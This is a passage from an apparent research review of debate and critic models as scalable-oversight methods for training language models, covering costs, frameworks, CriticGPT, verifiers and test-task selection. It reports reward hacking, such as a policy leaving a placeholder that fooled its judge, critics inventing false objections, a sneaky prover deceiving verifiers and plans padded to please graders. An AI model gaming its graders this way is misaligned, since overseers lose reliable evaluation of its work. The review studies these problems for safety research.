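Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of their longer, four-turn format. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates per question, or 512 debates. The policy was Qwen3-30B, which takes little compute to run because it uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

| Use of tokens | Per debate | Per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
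| Reading the exchange so far | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the weights | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

These add up to about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. The estimate excludes the judge, a small model that would probably add little to the cost. Running four versions of an experiment three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer policy could easily cost ten times as much. These costs are negligible for a frontier developer, though high for a student project.

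At full scale, debate should be compared with the same training without a critic. In the earlier example with groups of eight, debate took about three times as many responses as RLAIF. It adds proportionally less computation when the proposer's task is long, as when a coding agent works for hours and a critic then writes a short message about the result. Training both roles would take nine long attempts instead of eight, plus 16 critiques. The critics would still have to read the agent's work, but the attempts would account for most of the computation. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment with software tasks in which generating the attempts took 81.8% of the run time, even with four times as many processors for that stage as for updating the model.

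The lower learning rate could easily add more training time than the critiques do, because it lengthens every part of the run. A developer that expected debate to produce a clearly better model could still afford a run several times as long on selected tasks.

### What training systems could do before and after 2025

Before 2025, researchers who wanted to train two language models against each other had to simplify the problem. Liu and colleagues describe earlier self-play attempts that learned from stored games instead of new ones, adjusted only a small set of added weights, or used single-turn tasks. Debate researchers made similar compromises. Anthropic's 2023 debaters never had to respond to each other, and Arnesen and colleagues trained on pairs of finished speeches instead of running a live reinforcement learning loop.

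The common software was part of the problem. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verl, OpenRLHF and slime among the frameworks widely used in universities and industry. Feng and colleagues say that verl and two similar frameworks, ROLL and AReaL, are largely built around training a single model. *ProRL Agent* (2026) points out that changing how the model interacts with its surroundings often meant changing the training code too.

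SPIRAL removed several of these limits in June 2025. It updated all of a model's weights using new multi-turn games, on only eight processors. Other researchers released frameworks for training several agents together, including MARTI and PettingLLMs. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) extended GRPO to a main agent that calls helper agents a varying number of times, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) updates the main agent and its helpers together from complete runs. Most of these systems train agents to cooperate, but a framework that can give two agents separate rewards needs little change to give them opposing ones.

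Developers needed much of the same machinery to train agents that use tools over many turns. *AgentRL* (2025) describes a system that generates new attempts while the model is still learning from old ones, and adjusts advantages separately for each task, much as debate requires for each role. *PEARL* reports that companies increasingly overlap generation and learning in this way. Reflection did so when training Beam, using up to 1,920 processors to update the model and 8,576 to run it, and generated more than 100 million attempts over the whole campaign.

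Reflection's system also includes a judge, a fixed language model that reviews some attempts against written criteria after they pass automated checks. The judge can veto the pass before the reward reaches training. If the judge fails to respond after several tries, the attempt counts as a failure. Turning this into debate would mean generating a critic's message before the review and giving the critic an opposed reward.

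Long tasks would still be a problem because Beam's weights could change several times during a single attempt. Reflection found that differences in model version between attempts in the same group were the largest source of outdated training data. In a debate, a proposer that finished late might face a newer and stronger critic than one that finished early, so the two proposers' rewards wouldn't be comparable. This would be less of a problem for short debates about mathematics.

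The best evidence that training several players at once remains difficult comes from *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The company trained a coordinator model to divide a task among many copies that work in parallel. It kept these helpers fixed and updated only the coordinator, to avoid "credit assignment ambiguity and training instability". Credit assignment means working out which agent deserves the reward, and it is hard because the final answer can be correct even when a helper made mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the full details of the algorithm are not public, so outsiders can't easily check how serious these problems were.

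Credit assignment is easier in debate because there are only two players and prefix-then-diverge tests one turn at a time. Instability is harder to avoid, because debate may not work with a fixed critic, whereas Moonshot could keep its helpers fixed and still get a useful coordinator.

Google DeepMind's experiment nevertheless shows that at least one frontier developer can already run debate training on a capable model. Kenton and colleagues say that debate complicates the code and generally makes reinforcement learning harder, but not that either problem prevents the work. If software had been the main barrier, debate might have begun to appear in released models after 2025, but no such model is publicly known. This is weak evidence because developers disclose little and the large experiment is recent. The extra engineering is still a reason to choose a simpler grader when debate offers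 a gain of only about two points, especially if each new task needs its own learning rate, word limit and balance between the players.

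## Critic models such as CriticGPT and their use by developers

A developer can train a critic model by rewarding it for finding real flaws in answers. OpenAI built such critics to help the people who label its training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since trained models with automated judges that the companies keep improving during training. These methods keep parts of debate but leave out the contest between proposer and critic.

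### What earns the critic its reward

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4-based critic. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and warns that a folder with a similar name would also pass. For instance, the path of a file in "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

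A critic in a debate might raise the same objection as CriticGPT, but it earns reward for any objection that the judge believes. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, and OpenAI told the raters to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. ChatGPT did not train against CriticGPT and could not reply to it. Training is simpler without an opponent, but a false objection goes unchallenged unless the person reading it notices the error.

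### Hidden flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's earlier critic models to imitate critiques that people had written, without reinforcement learning. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

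Labelers then looked for flaws in new summaries, some with the help of eight model-written critiques and some without. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. For model-written summaries, unaided labelers found a flaw in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with help found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. In RLHF, rating changes like these would alter what the policy learns.

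People who see a list of criticisms may accept bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time when shown a list of criticisms and 27% of the time without one. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques made with this help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ones people found alone.

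The critics did not point out every flaw they could detect. Saunders and colleagues found a gap between how well a model could tell good answers from flawed ones and how well it could explain the flaws to a person, with no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that had a similar gap between how well it classified solutions and how well it persuaded the judge.

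### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, and when one does, raters may struggle to check an obscure criticism of it. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by deliberately inserting bugs into answers.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.)
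3. The same contractor compares critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

A rater who has planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has found it. Raters agreed with one another less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on comparisons of those critiques did much worse. CriticGPT therefore relied on people who already knew where a flaw was, whereas debate is meant for cases where nobody does. OpenAI hoped that a critic trained on planted flaws would also find natural ones.

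CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to criticize code both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimate that getting the same effect from a larger model, instead of from critic training, would take around 30 times as much pretraining compute, though they call this extrapolation naive.

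The evidence on natural bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement gives the same percentage for a different comparison, between CriticGPT's critiques and ChatGPT's.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search over 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

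reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ sets how much a longer critique is worth. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, and another quotes five and scores 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the short one wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best policy, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF data collection for each.

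Invented bugs matter more in ordinary work than in a test where every program has a bug. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic reports a bug in 80% of the faulty programs and 30% of the sound ones. It would report 16 real bugs and 24 invented ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. A second contractor preferred these joint critiques to those of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time. In debate, the proposer's rebuttal is supposed to filter out false criticisms, but here the filtering depends on the contractor's own knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers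 sometimes make labeling mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked answers first rated flawless down this far only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged and the critique may have swayed the reviewer. Still, the critic helped locate bad labels in the training data, even though about three-quarters of its warnings were wrong or too minor to matter much.

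McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but acknowledge that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF worse.

### Whether CriticGPT reached production

In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024), OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline" and planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. It did not report that a critic had helped label data for a released model.

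Integrating CriticGPT into OpenAI's RLHF pipeline would not have been a large step, since almost all the programs and answers in the research came from that pipeline, and the contractors came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. But OpenAI is not known to have publicly confirmed that it completed the integration, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra does not make clear whether it did.

### Prover-verifier games

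Another OpenAI project also used adversarial training, but without critiques. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to get models to write solutions that people could check. When they trained a model only to answer grade-school math problems correctly, its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

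In their game, a prover writes solutions and a much smaller verifier scores them. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers use the known answers to train a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, then train a new prover against it.

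Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions ended up as easy for people to judge as those of the starting model. However, it remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier's pretraining had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much compute as the prover's. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. The helpful prover also lost some accuracy at the end of each round, perhaps because it shared weights with the sneaky one. Kenton and colleagues had the same worry about their proposer and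 critic.

Kirchner and colleagues consider their game closer to consultancy than to debate because the verifier never sees both sides at once. The game also requires the correct answers, both to train the verifier and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. A developer could use it to make solutions clearer on problems with an answer key, but the tested version gives no reward for problems without one. OpenAI is not publicly known to have trained a released model this way.

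### A verifier that loses reward for invented flaws

Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because a program cannot grade an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with a reference answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a verifier to supply the reward instead. The verifier lists the problems in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's own reward in training was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's.

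This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score while complaining about errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques and trained a meta-verifier to do the same. The verifier's reward became the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw lowered its reward even when the final score was right. The average grade of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (The meta-verifier awarded those grades itself, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what it likes.)

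Debate researchers have proposed penalties for false criticism but have hardly tested them in training. DeepSeek could apply such a penalty because experts had labeled which criticisms were sound. Its verifier also earned no reward for giving a low score, so it had no incentive to criticize a good proof.

The model that writes the proofs must criticize its own work too. If s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the model's score for itself, its reward is

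0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the grade for its self-criticism. The table assumes that m is 1, the highest possible grade.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model always gets more reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and still more for fixing it. But the reward depends on the verifier's score, so a flawed proof that the verifier scores as correct gets full reward.

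As a defense, DeepSeek retrained the verifier on the newer proofs. At first, people labeled these proofs with help from the verifier's critiques, but in the last two rounds an automated procedure did the labeling. It ran many independent critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof counted as correct.

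Repeating the critique helps catch errors that the verifier sometimes misses. If one critique has a 20% chance of catching an error, 16 independent critiques will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Repetition does not help with an error that the verifier never detects. In that case, the procedure would label the bad proof correct and train the next verifier on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, which is reassuring for proofs that experts can still check.

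DeepSeek's finished model used a large amount of search to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, and experts assessed those proofs. DeepSeek thus obtained a useful reward without an opponent, for a task where answers are not simple to check.

### Models that judge their own answers

The training of general-purpose models has moved in a similar direction. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a "self-critique" reward for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The model writes several responses, then compares them in pairs against written rubrics, some of which are meant to discourage reward hacking. Moonshot keeps training the model to judge using tasks with verifiable answers, hoping to improve its more subjective judgments. The critic ranks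 responses but does not have to convince a separate judge that one is flawed.

DeepSeek went further with its general-purpose models, according to its 2026 report, *DeepSeek V4*. It uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. Instead, the model being trained evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this brings the model's reasoning into its evaluations and needs few human labels. But a model that judges its own work may overlook the mistakes it makes when writing.

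The report gives the source of reward for both easy and hard tasks, so its omission of debate is stronger evidence that debate was not used in training than the same omission from most release documents.

Training the judge does not remove the risk of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares trained and off-the-shelf judges with 4 billion parameters, each used to train a policy of the same size. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the trained judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with the off-the-shelf judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. A separate test found that the most accurate judge was not always the best one to train against.

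Researchers are also trying to improve critiques without making the critic an opponent. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws general criteria from human-written critiques and uses those criteria to reward a model's critiques of new answers. This improved results on seven tests of reward models and in policy training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent so that its advice keeps up with the agent's abilities. The critic and agent both learn from improvements in scores from one external reward model, so the critic can adapt without gaining from the agent's failure. But if the reward model is biased, both may learn to exploit the same bias.

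### Partial adoption or a different method

| Method | Critique | Adversarial training | Rebuttal | Separate judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate in Google DeepMind's experiment | Yes | Yes | In some runs | Yes, a smaller model |
| Critics by Saunders and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, a person |
| CriticGPT | Yes | Partly, through planted bugs that critics missed | No | Yes, a person |
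| Prover-verifier games | No | Yes | No | Yes, a smaller model |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Yes | No | No | No, the verifier both criticizes and scores |
| *Kimi K2* | Comparison using rubrics | No | No | No, the model judges itself |
| *DeepSeek V4* | Evaluation using rubrics | No | No | No, the model judges itself |

Critic models are arguably a partial adoption of debate. Saunders and colleagues cite debate as one of the proposals behind their work, and with models that are already trained, a single critique provides nearly all of debate's benefit. A developer that adds a critique to its grading adopts the part of debate with the best evidence.

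Critic models such as CriticGPT are better described as a different method from debate. McAleese and colleagues present CriticGPT as the first step of recursive reward modeling, a separate proposal in which people train assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to help evaluate harder tasks. The critics learn from people who can tell real flaws from invented ones, such as the contractor who planted a bug or the expert who graded a proof. Debate relies instead on an opponent with an incentive to expose false claims.

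This suggests one reason why developers have adopted trained critics and judges before debate. Developers can already label flaws in code and competition proofs, and they can use those labels to penalize false criticism directly, which the judges in debate experiments did poorly. On work where experts cannot label the flaws, a developer would have to trust that the critic's training carries over. McAleese and colleagues warn that a single critique may be substantially weaker on such work than a longer exchange such as debate.

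## The search for a task that needs debate

Researchers can show that debate training improved a model's answers only if they know which answers are right, and a developer who knows that can reward right answers directly. When nobody knows the right answers, researchers can't use ordinary tests to determine whether debate training improved the model's answers or only made them sound better.

Researchers work around this by choosing tasks with known answers and withholding the answers during training. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a model with the help of debate and researchers check whether the result reaches an expert's standard. Repeatable settings for such tests are hard to find, which is why so many experiments use debates about a story that the judge can't read.

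### Running out of test questions

A stand-in task needs labels that researchers can trust and questions that the starting model often gets wrong. Elasky and colleagues went through many datasets to find a few with both. They dropped HumanEval+ (short programming problems), the first version of ARC-AGI, and two sets of logic puzzles, ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, because their models already scored about as high as the label errors allowed. They rejected BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many labels were wrong, and kept a set of olympiad problems only after correcting its labels.

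Wrong labels do the most damage when a model is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong. About ten answers will be marked incorrect, but about half of those will actually be correct. A critic that endorsed those correct answers would count as having failed. Debates on BigCodeBench helped expose such errors. In the transcripts, Elasky and colleagues found problems whose tests didn't match their written specifications, and they used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

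Other researchers created room for improvement themselves. Arcadia Alignment gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight attempts at each question and kept those it solved between one and four times. With so few attempts, some easier questions get through: one that the model normally gets right 70% of the time would pass about one time in five. The general pattern held on 30 questions chosen with a looser filter. The first ARC-AGI was too easy in Elasky and colleagues' work but hard enough in Arcadia's, perhaps because Arcadia's debaters had no private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells and colleagues capped their model's reasoning to leave it room to improve.

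A developer would instead let the model reason at length and, on most of these questions, use an answer checker. The experiments can show that debate is able to improve a model, but none of them used a task where a developer would need debate.

### When debate should pay

Putting these results together, debate should be worth its cost on a task that meets four conditions.

- No program, reference answer or quick expert check can supply the reward.
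- The judge makes serious mistakes when it reads the answer alone.
- The critic notices flaws that the judge misses.
- The judge can check what the critic says about those flaws.

Many tasks without an answer key fail the second condition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgment of it is systematically flawed. It classes writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal. Ordinary human or AI feedback may therefore be enough for writing.

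The second and fourth conditions are hard to meet together, because a subject difficult enough to defeat the judge will often produce objections that the judge can't assess either. For example, suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A critic finds the real flaw in half of the wrong answers and raises a false objection to 20% of the right ones. The judge rejects an answer whenever it believes the objection. A discerning judge believes 90% of sound objections and 10% of false ones, while an undiscerning judge believes half of each. The last two rows show what happens if the critic learns in training to object to every answer, raising a false objection whenever it finds no real flaw.

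| Critic | Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Either | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Before training | Discerning | 88% | 22% | 66 points |
| Before training | Undiscerning | 81% | 30% | 51 points |
| Always objects | Discerning | 81% | 20% | 61 points |
| Always objects | Undiscerning | 45% | 20% | 25 points |

Even before training, the same critic clearly helps the discerning judge but is nearly useless to the undiscerning one. After training, it halves the undiscerning judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. So the best candidates for debate are tasks where flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm.

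### Long agent transcripts

Judging the record of an AI agent's work on a computer looks like a task that needs debate. The record may contain hundreds of screenshots, and the final state may not show what the agent did along the way. *OSWorld-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark for these agents, has a judge decide at every step which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that a single request could reach 500 megabytes, and that the researchers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A critic could direct the judge to the one screenshot where the agent deleted the wrong file, and the judge would only have to check that screenshot.

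A judge with tools can also look for that screenshot on its own. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that gather evidence before deciding, which an ordinary model judge cannot do, and finds that their advantage is uneven. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), being able to go back through an agent's screenshots and actions helped some judges and made no difference to others, because a judge must also work out what the evidence means for the user's request. When one model judged the transcripts without seeing the request, it called 98.9% of them successful, including those that the researchers had paired with the wrong request. A critic might help by explaining why evidence matters, as well as by finding it.

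Developers may see little need for either kind of help while plain judges seem adequate. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a reward from a single call to a Qwen model. On 100 example transcripts, that judge agreed with human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness, which the paper considered reliable enough for training. But a judge that agrees with people on fixed examples can still be easy for an agent to fool after thousands of attempts, as the RLAIF runs at Google DeepMind showed.

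No known published experiment has trained an agent through debate about its transcripts, or compared debate with a tool-using judge on the same transcripts. Suitable test material is starting to appear. *trajectory-judge* (2026) evaluates judges on transcripts whose labels are correct by construction, so any complaint about a clean transcript is a false alarm. Researchers could use the same transcripts to count a debate critic's false objections.

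### Research ideas and plans

Many debate researchers care most about applying debate to research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the example of an agent that completes a quantitative social science project, which even an expert would struggle to judge as a whole. The paper contributes a debate protocol and a proof that, without further assumptions about the human judgments, the protocol is optimal for each individual problem. The result is theoretical, and the closest training experiments use other methods.

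In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. They took questions from accepted machine learning papers and rewarded the model when its idea matched the method in the paper's abstract. Three copies of a larger model judged the match. Two compared the idea with the abstract and discussed each other's assessments, and the third gave the verdict.

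On 177 examples labeled by experts, 85% of the matches reported by a single judge were correct. All of the matches reported by the three-model panel were correct, but the panel found only 30% of the true matches. That trade-off is sensible for training, but the perfect score probably rests on few cases. If 60 of the 177 examples were true matches, the panel would have accepted 18, and a judge with 90% precision would get all 18 right about 15% of the time.

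The policy had also exploited the single judge by leaving a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then concluded that the idea matched.

This differs from debate as the 2018 proposal meant it, because no player earns a reward for defeating another and the panel needs the abstract as a reference answer. Salimi and colleagues tried versions with a critic but settled on one without, and they warn that too much criticism made the panel reject good ideas. Experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than the starting model's (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5), but the trained model had picked its best idea from ten attempts. The ratings also don't show how much the panel contributed compared with a single judge.

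In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta (2025) got a stronger result with no discussion between models. They had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements for each goal that a good plan should meet. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans without seeing the requirements, while a frozen copy of the model graded the plans against them. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. They also judged 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan.

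In smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the rubric mattered more than the size of the grader. A stronger model judged that the policy's plans satisfied 29.7% of requirements after training with the full method, but only 20.9% when the grader had no goal-specific requirements. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter grader with the 30-billion-parameter one raised the figure from 21.7% to 23.3%, but the run with the larger grader also had twice as many training steps.

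Rubrics did not prevent overoptimization. After about 120 steps, the frozen grader's scores for the main model kept rising, while scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, began to diverge from them. The plans were gaining superfluous detail, and the experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible. Goel and colleagues used the stronger model to decide when to stop, and chose the version from step 100. They point out that a frontier developer has no stronger grader to use. This problem is the best opportunity for debate in any of these studies. A critic trained alongside the policy could object to the padding, and a judge could recognize it fairly easily, but nobody is publicly known to have tried this.

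### Summaries and essays

Debate also seems partly suited to long summaries. If a summary invents a claim, a critic can quote the passage that contradicts it, and the judge only has to compare two sentences. If the summary leaves something out, the critic can quote what is missing, but the judge must still decide whether it was important enough to include. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes prompts for an advocate, a skeptic and an adjudicator who decides whether each sentence of a summary is faithful to its source. This applies debate at inference, not in training, and to faithfulness, which is easier to judge than omissions. A tool-using grader could also look up the same passages without a debate.

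*MADRAG* (2026) tested debate on essay grading, a fuzzier task, also without training. One model argued for an essay's strengths, another replied with the essay's weaknesses, and a judge gave the score. One exchange worked best, and agreement with the reference scores dropped sharply after a second round. When the judge saw only the argument about weaknesses, agreement fell almost to zero.

A single critique was enough for code and logic puzzles, where the judge could test a claimed error. But an essay always has weaknesses, and a judge who hears only about those cannot tell how much they should count. A defense may therefore help more on tasks like essay writing than it did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. If so, that would favor debate over critique alone and make the attack-only format in Google DeepMind's main experiment a poor model for these tasks.

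### When no single claim is wrong

Some of the most important judgments may not suit debate. Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer that might use many pieces of research by AI agents to decide whether its next model is safe to deploy. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance could be 10% or more. A critic who examines the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong, because each paper's stated uncertainty is correct and the mistake is in combining them as if they were independent.

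Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no good way to handle this because they break a claim into parts and rely on the parts combining simply. A critic could still raise the shared theory as an objection in free text, but the judge would then have to estimate how much the ten papers overlap, which is the kind of judgment that experts get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a problem is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in research.

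### Too early, or not good enough

One reading of this record is that developers do not need debate yet. They can still train on problems with checkable answers, pay experts to write rubrics, or use a stronger grader. As models overtake the people and models that grade them, these options will run out, and a critic as capable as the policy will be one of the few sources of help left. It is also encouraging that the three pairs that benefited in Elasky and colleagues' original experiments were the most capable of the five. Little of the past eight years' research went into training language models by debate, so the lack of a clear win comes from only a handful of attempts. *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that a competitive result may take as much investment as developers have put into RLHF.

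The less favorable reading is that if debate were a good method, researchers would have found at least one task where it clearly wins after eight years. Rubric grading went from an idea to a standard part of post-training in much less time. Debate's advantage has also tended to shrink when researchers made the comparison fairer, by showing the judge all the evidence or improving the simpler grader's prompt. The tasks tried so far should also have been the easy ones. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't help where answers are verifiable, it "almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". Debate training did help in Google DeepMind's experiment, but Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions. If debate's supporters always expect it to be needed a few model generations later, no result can count against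 it.

The two readings make different predictions.

| Prediction | Reading | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate helps more as the judge falls further behind the policy | Too early | Mixed. It helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge, but not the weakest judges of finished models |
| Experts prefer research plans from debate training to plans from rubric training | Too early | No known test |
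| Debate's lead disappears when a simpler grader gets equal compute and tuning | Not good enough | Partly tested. The lead shrank on code but did not vanish, and no known training run has matched both |
| On fuzzy tasks, critics win with objections that the judge can't check, and answers stop improving | Not good enough | Untested. Critics learned false objections on mathematics, but answers still improved |

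The first prediction matters most, because the case for waiting depends on it. The evidence is mixed because the judges were weak in different ways. Google DeepMind's weakened judge could still follow a short argument about mathematics, whereas the smallest judges of finished models often failed to check the critic's claims. Debate may therefore become more or less useful as the judge falls behind, depending on whether the judge loses the ability to find flaws or to confirm them. A human expert supervising a much more capable model could lose both.

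The record so far is better evidence about developers' current tasks, where simpler graders do nearly as well as debate, than about the tasks debate is meant for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making AI agents reliable, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and says it is premature to rank oversight methods for agents in production.

Researchers could test the second prediction without waiting for superhuman models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. The study by Goel and colleagues indicates how much expert time such a test would need. Three experts each spent up to 45 minutes on each of 100 goals, or up to 225 hours in total, and the result had a margin of error of about five percentage points. That would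 be enough to detect a large preference for debate over rubrics. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about seven times as many comparisons, or up to about 1,600 hours.

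## Debate research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

A shortage of researchers, or more urgent projects, could also keep debate out of released models. Staffing helps explain its absence from OpenAI's models, since all three researchers who proposed debate in 2018 had left the company by early 2021. It explains much less at Google DeepMind, where researchers have worked on debate for years and can train capable models.

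### OpenAI after the 2018 proposal

OpenAI's researchers designed debate before they could try it on language models. Geoffrey Irving, the proposal's first author, joined the company in 2017. Two colleagues tried RLHF on a language model that summer but couldn't get it to work, Irving recalled in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

OpenAI therefore studied debate between people first. In an early podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving discussed why AI safety needs social scientists. He hired Beth Barnes to run experiments in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes looked for ways that a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to block them, and tried again. This went well until the project got stuck on the obfuscated-arguments problem. Despite later work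 on prover-estimator debate, Irving said in June 2026 that the problem still had no good solution.

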